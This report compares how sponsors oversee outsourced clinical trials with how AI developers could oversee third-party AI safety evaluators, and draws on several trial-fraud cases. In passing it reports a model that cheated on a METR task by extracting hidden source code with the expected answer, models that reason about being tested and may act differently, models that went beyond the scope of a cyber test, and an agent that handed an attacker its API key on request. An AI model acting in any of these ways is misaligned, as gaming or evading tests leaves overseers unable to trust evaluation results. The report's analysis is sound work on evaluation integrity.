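# Overseeing third-party AI safety evaluators: lessons from clinical trial monitoring

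## Sponsors, evaluators and how clinical trials are monitored

In third-party AI safety evaluation, an organisation outside the company that built an AI model tests the model or reviews the company's safety claims. Evaluators test for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping to design a biological weapon, and for misbehaviour, such as deceiving users or getting around the developer's controls. Developers use the findings to decide whether to release a model and with which safeguards. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three forms of this work: outside teams run their own tests on a model, outside experts review the methods behind the developer's tests, and specialists such as biologists try the model on tasks from their field and rate the help it gives.

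Whoever commissions a clinical trial or an AI safety evaluation receives a report and has to decide how far to believe it. Drug companies have faced this problem for decades. They pay contractors to run much of their clinical research, most of the work happens in hospitals they do not control, and a false result can injure patients. The methods for checking outsourced trials are detailed and fairly old (the international standard dates from 1996), and some apply to AI evaluation better than others.

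### The roles in an outsourced trial

A clinical trial's sponsor, usually a drug company, commissions the study and is responsible for it. The sponsor may hire a contract research organisation (CRO) to run all or part of the trial. Doctors at the trial sites, mostly hospitals and clinics, treat the participants and record what happens to them. Monitors check the sites' work while the trial runs. They may be the sponsor's own staff, but very often they work for the CRO, which the sponsor must then oversee.

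Auditors and inspectors are further removed from the trial, as the next part explains. Many large trials also have an independent data monitoring committee, a small group of outside clinicians and statisticians. The committee compares the treatment groups as results accumulate and advises the sponsor to continue, change or stop the trial. The sponsor's team normally does not see those comparisons until the trial ends.

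| Role | In a drug trial | Nearest counterpart in an AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Drug company that commissions the trial and answers for it | Developer or government body that commissions the evaluation |
| Contract research organisation | Company that runs all or part of the trial for the sponsor | Evaluator: an outside organisation that tests the model or reviews safety claims |
| Trial site | Hospital or clinic that treats participants and keeps their charts | The computers on which the model attempts the tasks, at the evaluator or inside the developer |
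| Monitor | Employee of the sponsor or CRO who checks the sites during the trial | Sponsor's staff who check the evaluator's work while the tests run |
| Auditor | Someone outside the trial team who examines how the team ran and checked the trial | A second organisation, or developer staff with no part in the evaluation |
| Inspector | Official of a medicines regulator with legal powers | Official of a public authority with legal powers over the developer |
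| Independent data monitoring committee | Outside experts who see interim results and can advise stopping | No settled counterpart; a safety committee of the developer's board comes closest |

The comparison is weakest at the trial site. A hospital keeps its own charts, so neither the sponsor nor the CRO holds the first record of what happened to a patient. An AI evaluator usually does the work of both the CRO and the site. It runs the model, keeps the logs, grades the attempts and writes the report, with no one in between who might notice a discrepancy. Embedded evaluators, whose staff work inside a developer with access to non-public information, often do not hold the records independently either. For example, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the nonprofit research lab Transluce will assess OpenAI using devices and infrastructure that OpenAI provides.

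The same pilot has the closest equivalent to a data monitoring committee. Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce calls this committee independent, and it may well be in practice, but it is part of OpenAI's governance. The members of a trial's data monitoring committee come from outside the sponsor.

### Monitoring, audit and inspection

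Clinical research distinguishes monitoring from other terms that are near-synonyms in ordinary English. Monitoring is a continuing check on the sponsor's behalf while there is still time to correct the work. For example, in the third month of a company's trial of a blood-pressure drug, a monitor might compare the readings that one clinic reported with the clinic's charts, find two under the wrong date and ask the staff to correct them.

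In an audit, people who neither ran nor monitored a trial systematically examine it, including its monitoring. For example, the sponsor's quality department might audit four clinics and discover that at one of them the monitor signed off visits that never took place.

Inspectors work for the state's medicines regulator. Once the company applies to sell the drug, they visit a clinic and demand its records. They don't need an invitation from the company, and the regulator can disregard the clinic's data if the records are bad enough.

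In an AI evaluation, a developer's engineer might monitor the work by reading a sample of transcripts (the full logs of the model's attempts) in the week the evaluator produces them. A second firm might later audit the finished study, including the engineer's notes. Inspection would require an authority with the legal power to demand the same transcripts.

### Who stays responsible

These practices follow Good Clinical Practice, a guideline of the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where medicines regulators and the drug industry agree on common technical rules. The current version, E6(R3), covers outsourcing in Principle 10. The European Medicines Agency's consolidated edition, *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), allows a sponsor to transfer its tasks to others, but overall responsibility for the conduct of the trial, including the quality and integrity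 of the data, still "resides with the sponsor". The sponsor should also keep appropriate oversight of the transferred tasks, and essential records should be available on request to monitors, auditors and regulators.

E6(R3) replaces "CRO" with the broader term "service provider", according to *ICH E6R2 to ICH E6R3 Comparison* (2025), from the Association of Clinical Research Professionals (ACRP). The new term also covers central laboratories and the vendors of data and electronic systems, according to *ICH-GCP E6(R3) Service Provider Changes*, a summary from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). That summary lists the sponsor's duties in order: assessing the provider before hiring it, putting the tasks in a written agreement, monitoring performance during the trial, and ensuring that problems affecting participants or data get prompt attention.

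The EMA's committee for human medicines adopted the main text of ICH E6(R3) on 12 December 2024, ICH's regulatory members endorsed it on 6 January 2025, and it took effect in the European Union on 23 July 2025. The US Food and Drug Administration released it as final guidance in September 2025 (Galio, 2026, *ICH E6(R3) Unpacked*). FDA guidance recommends practices but does not by itself bind companies. ICH adopted a second annex, which covers topics such as remote data collection and the use of real-world data, on 3 June 2026. The annex is due to take effect in the EU on 15 January 2027 (EMA, *ICH E6 Good clinical practice*).

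Retained responsibility gives the sponsor a reason to check a contractor's data before submitting it. A drug company that submits invented data cannot satisfy the regulator by blaming the contractor.

AI developers have accepted a similar principle in words. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic wrote that "the safety of our models remains our responsibility", whether or not it uses evaluators. It also acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. OpenAI made the same point about standards two months later, in a statement to NPR for *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Developers therefore have no guideline that defines adequate oversight of their evaluators.

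### Who evaluates whom in December 2026

On 18 September 2026, Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), assessing alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and testing safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years.

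METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most advanced models, followed on 15 October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also lists SecureBio as an evaluator and mentions early discussions with Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By then, six METR staff had moved into Anthropic's offices with company hardware, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic does not pay METR for this. METR takes no donations from AI companies or their employees and is funded by individuals, charities and government bodies, including the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

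OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations:

- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months. They will examine whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' controls, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.
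- Transluce has six weeks to review the company's internal alignment tests. It accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.
- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes each evaluator's terms and remarks that Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work. That seems right, and is a reason not to count all four evaluators as the same kind of check. Their access is also narrower than the "employee-like" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees.

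Less is public about other developers. Google DeepMind and Meta, along with Anthropic and OpenAI, worked with METR on a study of whether AI models could start operating without permission inside the companies that built them. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* summarises the study.

Governments also test models, mainly through UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both test models before release with the developers' permission, so in that role they are not inspectors in the clinical sense. UK AISI also runs its own evaluations. OpenAI has described one that began on 25 July 2026, in which models from OpenAI and another laboratory went beyond the scope of a cybersecurity test. In a study like that, the institute is both sponsor and evaluator, so it has to check its own work as a sponsor would check a contractor's.

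### Careless work and bent work

A report from any of these organisations can be wrong because the evaluator did careless work or invented results, or because it skewed the work to please the sponsor. In the first case, a broken tool might have made the model fail at tasks it could have done, or someone might have run five attempts where the plan called for ten and made up the other five results. The sponsor is then misled. In the second case, an evaluator hoping for the next contract or for continued access might put less effort into elicitation (the prompts and tools that bring out a model's full ability), or settle doubtful cases in the sponsor's favour and soften a sentence in the summary. The sponsor then gets what it wanted, while regulators, customers and the public are misled.

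A sponsor's own monitoring is well suited to catching careless or invented work. The sponsor wants to find such work because it will have to answer for a decision made on bad data. The fault can also usually be detected, because the report lists a success where the log records a failure or no log exists.

A sponsor's monitor may not catch an evaluation skewed in the sponsor's favour, because the monitor reports to the sponsor and the logs may match the report perfectly. METR's (2026) evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a result can depend on scoring choices. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", roughly the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which the model succeeds half the time. This model cheated unusually often; in one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. When METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, the estimate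 was 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, and excluding them gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

METR published all three figures and said that none was a robust measurement. An evaluator eager to reassure could have published only the 11.3, and nobody would have thought it odd, because that figure comes from METR's standard method. A monitor could then have checked every transcript against the results table and found nothing to correct.

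Monitoring can even add to the bias. If a sponsor queries every alarming result but accepts reassuring ones without checking them, it will remove only the errors that make results look worse, even if each correction is justified.

All of this can happen without bad faith if the evaluator does not want to lose the relationship. Anthropic pays Accenture for its evaluation, and Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, as Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither exists yet. Taking no money helps but does not guarantee independence. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, citing the strong social ties to AI company staff that METR itself discloses and Anthropic's ability to revoke whatever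 authority METR has there.

METR's later publications count against the strongest version of that charge. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, an unwelcome finding for a sponsor. Yet in a companion report of the same date, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Outsiders can see that METR is willing to disagree in public, but they cannot retrace its reasons or tell from one disagreement how it settled closer calls. Detecting biased work requires someone whom the sponsor neither pays nor can dismiss, which is why clinical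 research added other checks besides monitoring.

### Where AI evaluation differs from a drug trial

The most helpful difference from clinical trials is that an evaluator can usually rerun an AI test. A sponsor who doubts a result can give the same model the same tasks and check whether the success rate is similar. A patient goes through a course of treatment only once, so a monitor can only check a doubtful reading against the patient's chart. Some clinical methods therefore seem indirect by comparison, since monitors spend much of their work inferring from records what nobody can observe again.

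Outsiders can repeat a test only if they have the time and access to the model in the same configuration. Before the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, UK AISI could not properly test whether the safeguards in the final configuration worked, and Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* complains that the public had to rely on OpenAI's word. Some tests are also expensive. When OpenAI studied how harmful a malicious user could make its downloadable gpt-oss models by retraining them, it asked outsiders to review its methods rather than repeat the experiments, because few organisations beyond the major laboratories have the infrastructure to run them.

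A harder problem is that the model may notice the test. Trial participants know that they are in a trial, but they cannot choose to shrink a tumour. A language model can produce reasoning about whether it is being evaluated and behave accordingly. Apollo Research found such reasoning about alignment tests in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, against 43% for an earlier version of GPT-5.5, according to Forkast. Apollo cautioned that the newer model might be less aware of tests or might only show its awareness less. If a model behaves differently because it notices a test, repeating the test would reproduce the same distortion. An honest evaluator with flawless records can therefore still report a misleading result, and checks on the evaluator would not reveal it.

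Models also change within weeks, while a drug stays the same molecule through years of trials. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) appeared on 5 March and METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, with GPT-5.5 in between. Those three models came within sixteen weeks, about the length of Apollo's whole stay at OpenAI. If monitors followed the clinical timetable and visited every month or two, they would report on a model the developer had already replaced. Waiting for the finished product doesn't help much either. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise while a developer uses a model internally, often long before release.

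Finally, there are few AI safety evaluators. A drug company dissatisfied with one CRO can choose among many others. In AI, the same evaluators review different developers. Between 20 October and 5 November 2026, METR posted two reviews of Anthropic's risk report and an account of a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring. A developer that finds fault with its evaluator may have nobody comparable to turn to, and an evaluator that falls out with one developer loses a large share of its potential clients. The overlap also makes comparing results across companies less useful as a check that sponsors might otherwise rely on. If METR's methods had a flaw, it could affect its work at both companies, and comparing the two sets of results would not reveal it.

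## How outsourced testing has failed in medicine and toxicology

A fault at one testing contractor can affect every company that relies on it, as happened on a large scale in American toxicology. In the early 1970s, a laboratory near Chicago ran more than a third of the country's privately conducted toxicity tests, and its staff made up some of the data. The later cases, all from medicine, involve an antibiotic trial with a dishonest doctor in Alabama, two Indian CROs that tested generic drugs, and a contractor in Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trial, where the allegations remain unproven.

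### Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories

Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT) tested chemicals on animals for scores of companies, which sent the results to regulators as evidence of safety. By the early 1970s, it had run about 22,000 toxicology studies (Rosner and Markowitz, 2023, *“Ashamed” to Put His Name to It*). Regulators mostly took such reports on trust before the mid-1970s, according to *Development in the 1970s*, a history from RQA, an association of research quality professionals.

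The chemical company Monsanto, IBT's largest client, hired IBT in 1969 to run two-year rat studies of polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs). Manufacturers used PCBs in electrical equipment, paints and plastics, and scientists had begun to find them in wildlife and human tissue. Philip Smith, an assistant toxicologist at IBT, later testified that wild rats got into the rooms, bred with escaped test animals and chewed the feet of caged ones. Dead rats rotted until nobody could examine their tissue, and staff replaced some with live ones without recording it. Staff skipped some weighings, so Paul Wright, who directed the laboratory, made up the weights "out of his head". Another IBT toxicologist, Otis Fancher, wrote to colleagues in 1972 that he was ashamed to publish the work, but IBT still sent out its reports.

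Monsanto was badly placed to catch any of this. Wright had worked there until 1970 and returned in late 1972 as its toxicology manager. The company also tried to influence IBT's results. When one study linked PCBs to thin eggshells, Monsanto had IBT repeat some of the work with cleaned-up samples, hoping for a higher safe dose. In 1975, IBT's draft report called one PCB product "slightly tumorigenic". A Monsanto manager asked IBT to change this to "does not appear to be carcinogenic", and IBT's Joseph Calandra did so.

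In 1976, about six years after the PCB studies began, FDA staff noticed inconsistent data in an IBT study, and an FDA expert visited the laboratory. The following year, a Monsanto vice-president asked IBT's president whether the company's long-term rodent studies involved fraud. The president admitted to "extrapolation" and faulty interpretation, and guessed that this counted as fraud. FDA auditors eventually found 618 of 867 IBT studies (71%) invalid, according to *What Are Good Laboratory Practices (GLP)?*, a guide by the laboratory supplier OnePointe Solutions.

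In 1983 a federal court convicted Wright and two colleagues of fraud over a study of an antibacterial agent, which the FDA had allowed in soaps based on IBT's reports. According to the indictment, their report understated how many animals had died and hid that many had been on the test for much less than the stated 24 months. IBT paid a heavy fine and closed, according to RQA's *USA Population Safety at Risk*. The EPA, the US environmental regulator, noted that year that many pesticides needed lengthy retesting. Monsanto paid $1.4 million for Wright's defence and was still citing the PCB studies in its safety data sheets in 1985. Rosner and Markowitz have both been expert witnesses against Monsanto, which may influence their choice of documents, but the most damaging passages are from the company's own memos.

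According to its inspection guidance, the FDA also found faults at other laboratories and issued good laboratory practice regulations on 22 December 1978. Such rules govern how a laboratory is run, keeps its animals and documents each test. They make it harder to fabricate data, such as a rat's weight. But the company that wants its product approved still picks the laboratory and pays it, and ENSSER, a network of scientists critical of industry testing, argues that governments should have set up an independent system instead. The reworded cancer finding supports ENSSER's argument, because better record-keeping would not have prevented it.

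### Ketek Study 3014

In 2001 the drug company Aventis began a safety study of Ketek, an antibiotic that the FDA had not yet approved. More than 1,800 doctors, most of them in ordinary practice, enrolled about 24,000 patients. Aventis hired PPD, a contract research organization, to monitor the doctors, and a commercial ethics board, Copernicus Group, was responsible for protecting the patients. The fullest public record is the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Ketek Clinical Study Fraud* (2008), the transcript of a hearing at which monitors, company executives and FDA criminal investigators testified.

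Aventis paid doctors $400 for each patient they enrolled. Anne Kirkman-Campbell, who practised alone in Gadsden, Alabama, and had never run an FDA-regulated study, enrolled 407 patients in three months, about 1% of the town's adults. The study plan recommended at most 50 patients per doctor, and another doctor in Gadsden had enrolled 12.

The checks made during enrolment came too late or covered too little. PPD first visited the site in November 2001, after 65 patients had joined, and saw only minor sloppiness. In January 2002 Aventis sent an auditor on his first assignment. He expected about 100 patients, found about 360, and spent the two-day visit on consent forms without examining the medical data in depth. He told the study team he was uneasy and asked for more monitoring, but enrolment ended within days.

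PPD's Ann Marie Cisneros visited in February. She found discrepancies in every consent form she reviewed and one blatant forgery, and the records showed patients enrolling on days when the office was closed. PPD staff also noticed that blood results from different patients were suspiciously alike, as if someone had divided one person's blood among several tubes. Cisneros was worried enough to call Copernicus, which monitors did not normally do. A Copernicus employee typed up a note of the call, but the matter went no further until the company found the note in January 2008.

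On 4 March PPD laid out its concerns to Aventis in a conference call. Aventis gave the blood results to a statistician. He lacked the baseline data for the analysis he preferred, so he compared the variability at Kirkman-Campbell's practice with that at one other site and found no conclusive sign of fraud. He also examined the log of the telephone system through which doctors enrolled patients, which showed a new patient every 50 to 70 seconds. According to Douglas Loveland, an FDA special agent, the statistician did not know that the log was a sign of fraud and concluded that the doctor was very good at using the system. Aventis dealt with many of PPD's other concerns through memos recording that Kirkman-Campbell had received more training, but nobody resolved the allegation of forgery. Copernicus received 83 of the memos three months after her part in the study closed and did not read them.

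Aventis submitted the study to the FDA on 23 July 2002. In October a routine FDA inspection exposed the fraud, eleven months after PPD's first visit and nearly eight months after Cisneros's. The FDA (2007) noted in a warning letter that shortly before the inspection, PPD had spent three days at the practice preparing it for the inspectors. Kirkman-Campbell pleaded guilty and received a 57-month prison sentence.

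Most of Kirkman-Campbell's patients existed, although press accounts sometimes describe them as invented, and their real medical files made the fraud harder to spot. Paul Chew, testifying for Aventis's successor company, said that only one patient was completely made up, but that many of the others did not know they were in a trial. The FDA's agents learned this by talking to patients, which Aventis had not done. Kirkman-Campbell had also joined a migraine study for another drug company, GSK. Cisneros had warned a contact at GSK, and testified that, as far as she knew, GSK and PPD audited the practice and found nothing. FDA agents then read three or four of the files and spoke to people named in them. Some were drug company sales representatives who had no migraines and had taken part because the doctor asked them to.

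Witnesses disagreed about whether Aventis knew of the fraud. Cisneros told the committee that "I knew it, PPD knew it, and Aventis knew it." Chew replied that the company had investigated in good faith and could not confirm fraud, though he wished it had called the FDA. Loveland could not prove beyond reasonable doubt that Aventis knew, because it had an answer to each individual allegation. More usefully, he criticized how the company decided whether to submit the data. The study director had told him that the data would go to the FDA unless there was reasonable proof of fraud. But the FDA needs reliable data, and sloppy data are unreliable whether or not anyone lied, so Aventis had ample reason to hold back Kirkman-Campbell's results in March 2002. PPD's contract let it report a doctor to Aventis, but not remove her from the study or go to the FDA.

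The FDA also handled the discovery poorly. In January 2003 a majority of its advisory committee voted for approval after discussing Study 3014, many of them unaware of the data problems. According to the Pink Sheet's *Contentious Ketek correspondence*, FDA officials later said they had kept quiet to protect a continuing investigation and had used the study only to look for evidence against the drug. An FDA agent proposed inspecting about 70 high-enrolling sites, but officials declined. The agency had visited eight, more than its usual one or two. Senator Grassley's office reported in *Grassley slams FDA for citing fraudulent safety study* that by March 2004 an FDA memo had described "multiple instances of fraud" and concluded that nobody could vouch for the data from any site.

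The FDA approved Ketek that year, saying it had not relied on Study 3014. In 2006 a medical journal described three patients with liver damage after taking the drug. By October 2007 the FDA had barred its use for sinusitis and bronchitis and left it available for pneumonia, according to Drug Store News' *U.S. regulators chastize Sanofi for failing to monitor study* (2007). The study Aventis submitted could not settle whether Ketek carried this risk, though even an honest study might have missed it.

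### GVK Biosciences and Synapse Labs

Makers of generic drugs commonly outsource their bioequivalence studies, which test whether a generic delivers the same amount of active substance to the body as the original. A single CRO may run these studies for many manufacturers, as GVK Biosciences did at a site in Hyderabad.

French inspectors visited the site in May 2014, according to Mezher's *EMA Recommends Suspending Drugs over GVK Data Integrity Issues* (2015). They found falsified electrocardiograms (tracings of the heart's electrical activity) in all nine studies they examined. Outsourcing-Pharma's *GVK is 'respectful' of EMA recommendation and is working with customers* (2015) reported that staff appeared to have recorded one person's heart and filed the tracings under several volunteers' names. The practice seemed to have gone on for at least five years.

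In January 2015 the European Medicines Agency recommended suspending every medicine whose approval rested mainly on studies by GVK Biosciences in Hyderabad. The agency had reviewed more than 1,000 forms and strengths of medicines, and over 300 could stay on sale because other sources provided enough data, according to its *GVK Biosciences*. The recommendation covered about 700 others, according to Pharmaceutical Executive's *GVK Bioscienvces* (2015). The agency upheld it that May, after manufacturers of seven medicines asked for a re-examination. Countries could keep a medicine on sale if patients had no adequate alternative, but its manufacturer then had 12 months to supply new data, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *EMA re-confirms drug suspensions due to faulty trial data from GVK Biosciences* (2015).

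European regulators stopped trusting the whole site, although the agency had no evidence that any of these medicines was harmful or ineffective. ECGs check the volunteers' health and play no part in the comparison of drug levels that determines bioequivalence. The regulators' distrust still seems reasonable, because staff who faked heart tracings for years might also have faked blood results, and nobody could take the blood samples again.

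Much the same happened at Synapse Labs, a CRO in Pune. Spain's medicines agency inspected it and questioned the validity of its data. Inspectors found irregular study data, inadequate documentation and computer systems that could not manage the data properly (ECA Academy, *EMA recommends Suspension of Medicines following GCP Inspection of a CRO*). The European Medicines Agency opened a review of over 400 medicines in July 2023 (ECA Academy, *CHMP confirms Suspension of Marketing Authorizations with Studies of Synapse Labs*). It recommended suspending many of them in December 2023 and confirmed the recommendation on 21 March 2024 (European Medicines Agency, *Synapse Labs Pvt. Ltd*, 2024).

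Dozens of manufacturers may have had the chance to notice something at these two sites, yet regulators credit only inspectors in their announcements. The usual way of checking may partly explain the failure at GVK. A monitor who checks one volunteer's reported ECG against the file will find a matching tracing. The copying becomes visible only when someone compares tracings from several volunteers. Austrian and German inspectors caught another Indian laboratory, Panexcell, partly because samples from different patients were exceptionally similar, according to CPHI Online's *Europe's CHMP recommends suspension of medicines tested by Panexcell over flawed studies*. PPD's staff had noticed the same kind of resemblance in the Alabama blood results.

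### Ventavia

In autumn 2020, Ventavia Research Group ran three Texas sites in Pfizer's main COVID-19 vaccine trial. Its role was closer to a hospital's than to PPD's, because its staff vaccinated volunteers and recorded what happened to them. Brook Jackson, a regional director who worked there briefly, took her account of the sites to the medical journal The BMJ, which published it in November 2021 in Thacker's article *Researcher blows the whistle on data integrity issues in Pfizer’s vaccine trial*.

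Jackson alleged that Ventavia had falsified data, used poorly trained vaccinators and followed up side effects slowly. She also said it had "unblinded" patients, meaning that people who were not supposed to know could find out who got the vaccine and who got a placebo. Staff who checked quality could not keep up with the number of problems, according to Total Health's *BMJ reports on COVID-19 vaccine trial whistleblower*. Jackson complained repeatedly to her superiors and then emailed the FDA. Ventavia dismissed her shortly afterwards. The FDA did not follow up her complaint, and Pfizer later hired Ventavia for four more trials, according to The Wire Science.

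Pfizer said that it had investigated a complaint about Ventavia in 2020 and found nothing that would invalidate the trial's data. The FDA said that it had full confidence in the data behind the vaccine's authorisation. The BMJ's *Responses to BMJ investigation* reports that Ventavia did not answer the journal's questions but made statements to other media. These replies concern the trial as a whole and do not settle the individual allegations. Science-Based Medicine's *What the heck happened to The BMJ?* attacked the BMJ article, its author and the journal's recent investigative reporting.

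Jackson had sued Ventavia, Pfizer and the CRO ICON in January 2021 under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf over public money obtained by deception. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Texas dismissed the case on 31 March 2023 (*Order and Opinion Granting Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, 2023). The litigation continued, and the court later allowed the US government to step in and have the suit dismissed. Jackson challenged that decision in a federal appeals court, according to Bowden's *Whistleblower Protections and Government Intervention*. No court has held a trial on whether the allegations are true.

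Ventavia's data stayed in the trial and the vaccine stayed on the market. The trial enrolled about 44,000 people at some 150 sites, so its main result would probably have held even if the data from all three of Ventavia's sites had been worthless. In the IBT and GVK cases, by contrast, whole studies depended on one contractor.

### How the failures came to light

| Case | Monitor or auditor | Whistleblower or internal critic | Inspector | Statistics | Sponsor's reason not to look |
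|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial Bio-Test | No known alarm | Toxicologist complained to colleagues in 1972 | FDA exposed the fraud from 1976 | Inconsistent data prompted the visit | Monsanto wanted evidence that PCBs were safe |
| Ketek Study 3014 | Aventis's auditor and PPD raised concerns, January to March 2002 | Monitor called the ethics board, which did nothing | FDA exposed the fraud in October 2002 | Aventis's analysis found no fraud | Aventis wanted the study to support approval |
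| GVK Biosciences | No alarm in regulators' accounts | None in regulators' accounts | France exposed it in May 2014 | No known role | Clients' products depended on the studies |
| Synapse Labs | No alarm in regulators' accounts | None in regulators' accounts | Spain exposed it by July 2023 | No known role | Clients' products depended on the studies |
| Ventavia (alleged) | Quality staff reportedly overwhelmed | Jackson told the FDA in 2020, then The BMJ | No follow-up by the FDA | No known role | Pfizer needed results quickly in a pandemic |

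Inspectors exposed four of the five contractors or sites, but in the Ketek case monitors had already found most of the problems. As Loveland put it, "They hire PPD to pick it up, and PPD picked it up." The monitors' warnings went to the company that wanted to use the data. A rule allowing PPD to take unresolved concerns to the regulator would have helped more than better detection. Even that might not have been enough, since Jackson did reach the regulator, which apparently did not investigate.

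Statistical analysis has a mixed record of detecting fraud. Odd numbers led the FDA to IBT, but a weak analysis at Aventis gave false reassurance. This is a reason to give analysts a proper comparison group and tell them what the suspected fraud would look like. It also suggests that a forged signature should still count as evidence of fraud when the statistical analysis finds none.

The Ketek and Monsanto cases suggest that sponsors are less interested in catching invented data when the data are favorable to them. An AI developer that receives a reassuring evaluation shortly before a planned release would be in a similar position to Aventis in the spring of 2002. Still, the last column of the table cannot show that motive caused the failures, because the sponsors of thousands of sound trials also have a reason not to look for problems.

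During the European suspensions, over 300 of the GVK medicines stayed on sale because someone else had produced usable data. The equivalent for an AI developer would be a second evaluator's results on the same question, obtained before anyone has reason to doubt the first.

These cases don't show how often contractors cheat. They are famous because the problems were large, or because prosecutors, legislators or journalists took them up. A case in which a monitor catches invented data early and the sponsor closes the site is unlikely to attract that attention, so the table almost certainly understates what monitors achieve. It also omits undetected fraud. A rough figure exists for Study 3014, where an Aventis employee told Loveland that 18 of the roughly 1,800 doctors (1%) had significant violations of good clinical practice. That figure includes only the problems Aventis knew about, and many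 of those may have been carelessness rather than fraud.

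## Checking an evaluator's competence and independence before hiring

Some warning signs in these cases were visible before the data came in. A visitor to IBT's animal rooms in the early 1970s would almost certainly have seen the rotting rats, and Kirkman-Campbell had never run an FDA-regulated study. Drug companies now try to learn such things before they sign a contract, through a process called qualification. It covers a contractor's competence thoroughly but its independence only lightly, because a CRO works openly for the drug company and nobody expects it to be neutral. An AI evaluator should be independent as well as competent, so sponsors have to look to medical journals, regulators and accountants for rules on independence.

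### How a drug sponsor qualifies a CRO

ICH E6(R3) largely leaves it to sponsors how to assess a CRO. Details vary between companies, though the usual order is roughly this:

1. The sponsor sends the CRO a questionnaire about its history, finances, staff turnover, subcontractors, computer systems and past inspections.
2. The sponsor's quality staff read the CRO's standard operating procedures (its written instructions for routine work) and the CVs and training records of the people it plans to assign.
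3. Auditors visit, often for a day or two. They ask employees to demonstrate tasks, and they pull the file of a finished study to see whether anyone followed the procedures.
4. The sponsor calls former clients and looks up what regulators have published about the CRO, such as FDA warning letters.
5. The quality department approves the CRO, rejects it or approves it with conditions. For example, a CRO with an outdated procedure for reporting side effects might start managing data at once, but handle safety reports only after it has rewritten the procedure and retrained its staff.

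Sponsors usually requalify a contractor every few years, or sooner after a serious problem. The site visit is the most important part of the process, because a contractor can write excellent procedures and ignore them. But auditors only see how people work during the visit. GVK's clients presumably qualified it, yet its staff apparently faked heart tracings for at least five years.

### The same steps for an AI evaluator

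Before sending a questionnaire, an AI sponsor needs to know what it is hiring for. According to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of leading developers, outside assessments can confirm a developer's safety claims, add an independent method or supply extra expertise. These jobs require different people. Good engineers can rerun a developer's cybersecurity test, but it takes a virologist to judge whether a model's advice on growing a virus would work.

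A sponsor can judge an evaluator's technical skill against the best-practice document that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), a group of nine countries and the European Union, issued in July. The evaluator's past reports are probably better evidence than its answers to a questionnaire. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a template in which auditors justify their choices and state their limitations and assumptions. The sponsor can check how much of this information appears in two of the evaluator's reports. It can also pay for a small pilot on a model whose abilities it already knows. If the evaluator gets far fewer successes than the developer's engineers did on the same tasks, its elicitation is weak.

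Any evaluator that has run thousands of attempts has made mistakes, so one that reports none has either not looked for them or not disclosed them. The sponsor should ask who found each of the evaluator's last few errors, how long that took, and whether the evaluator corrected anything it had published.

An evaluator's references are hard to check because its former clients are mostly the sponsor's competitors, and a careful evaluator won't discuss them. METR's staff, for instance, use codenames for unreleased models, and METR warns in its confidentiality policy that even confirming a lack of access can reveal information. The sponsor may have to ask the other developers directly, and take their rivalry into account when weighing their answers.

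Conditional approval is easy to adapt from clinical trials to AI evaluation. A sponsor could let a new evaluator test its public models immediately and withhold unreleased ones until the evaluator has fixed the gaps in its security.

### Security and safe test environments

An evaluator may have access to unreleased models, records of their hidden reasoning, and transcripts that would help a criminal. In February, METR (2026) described how it protects such material. Only the researchers on a given evaluation can see the model's output, new employees practise handling sensitive questions in mock interviews, and staff keep a log of slips and near misses. METR also had a SOC 2 Type I certification, which means that accountants had examined the design of its security controls on a single date. A Type II examination tests whether the controls worked over several months.

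In March, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, using an AI-written application with a flaw that silently disabled the login check. An attacker found the server and got an agent's API key, the credential that gives a program access to a model, by asking the agent for it. The attacker then used METR's account for three weeks, spending about $600,000 in credits that the model's developer had given METR for free.

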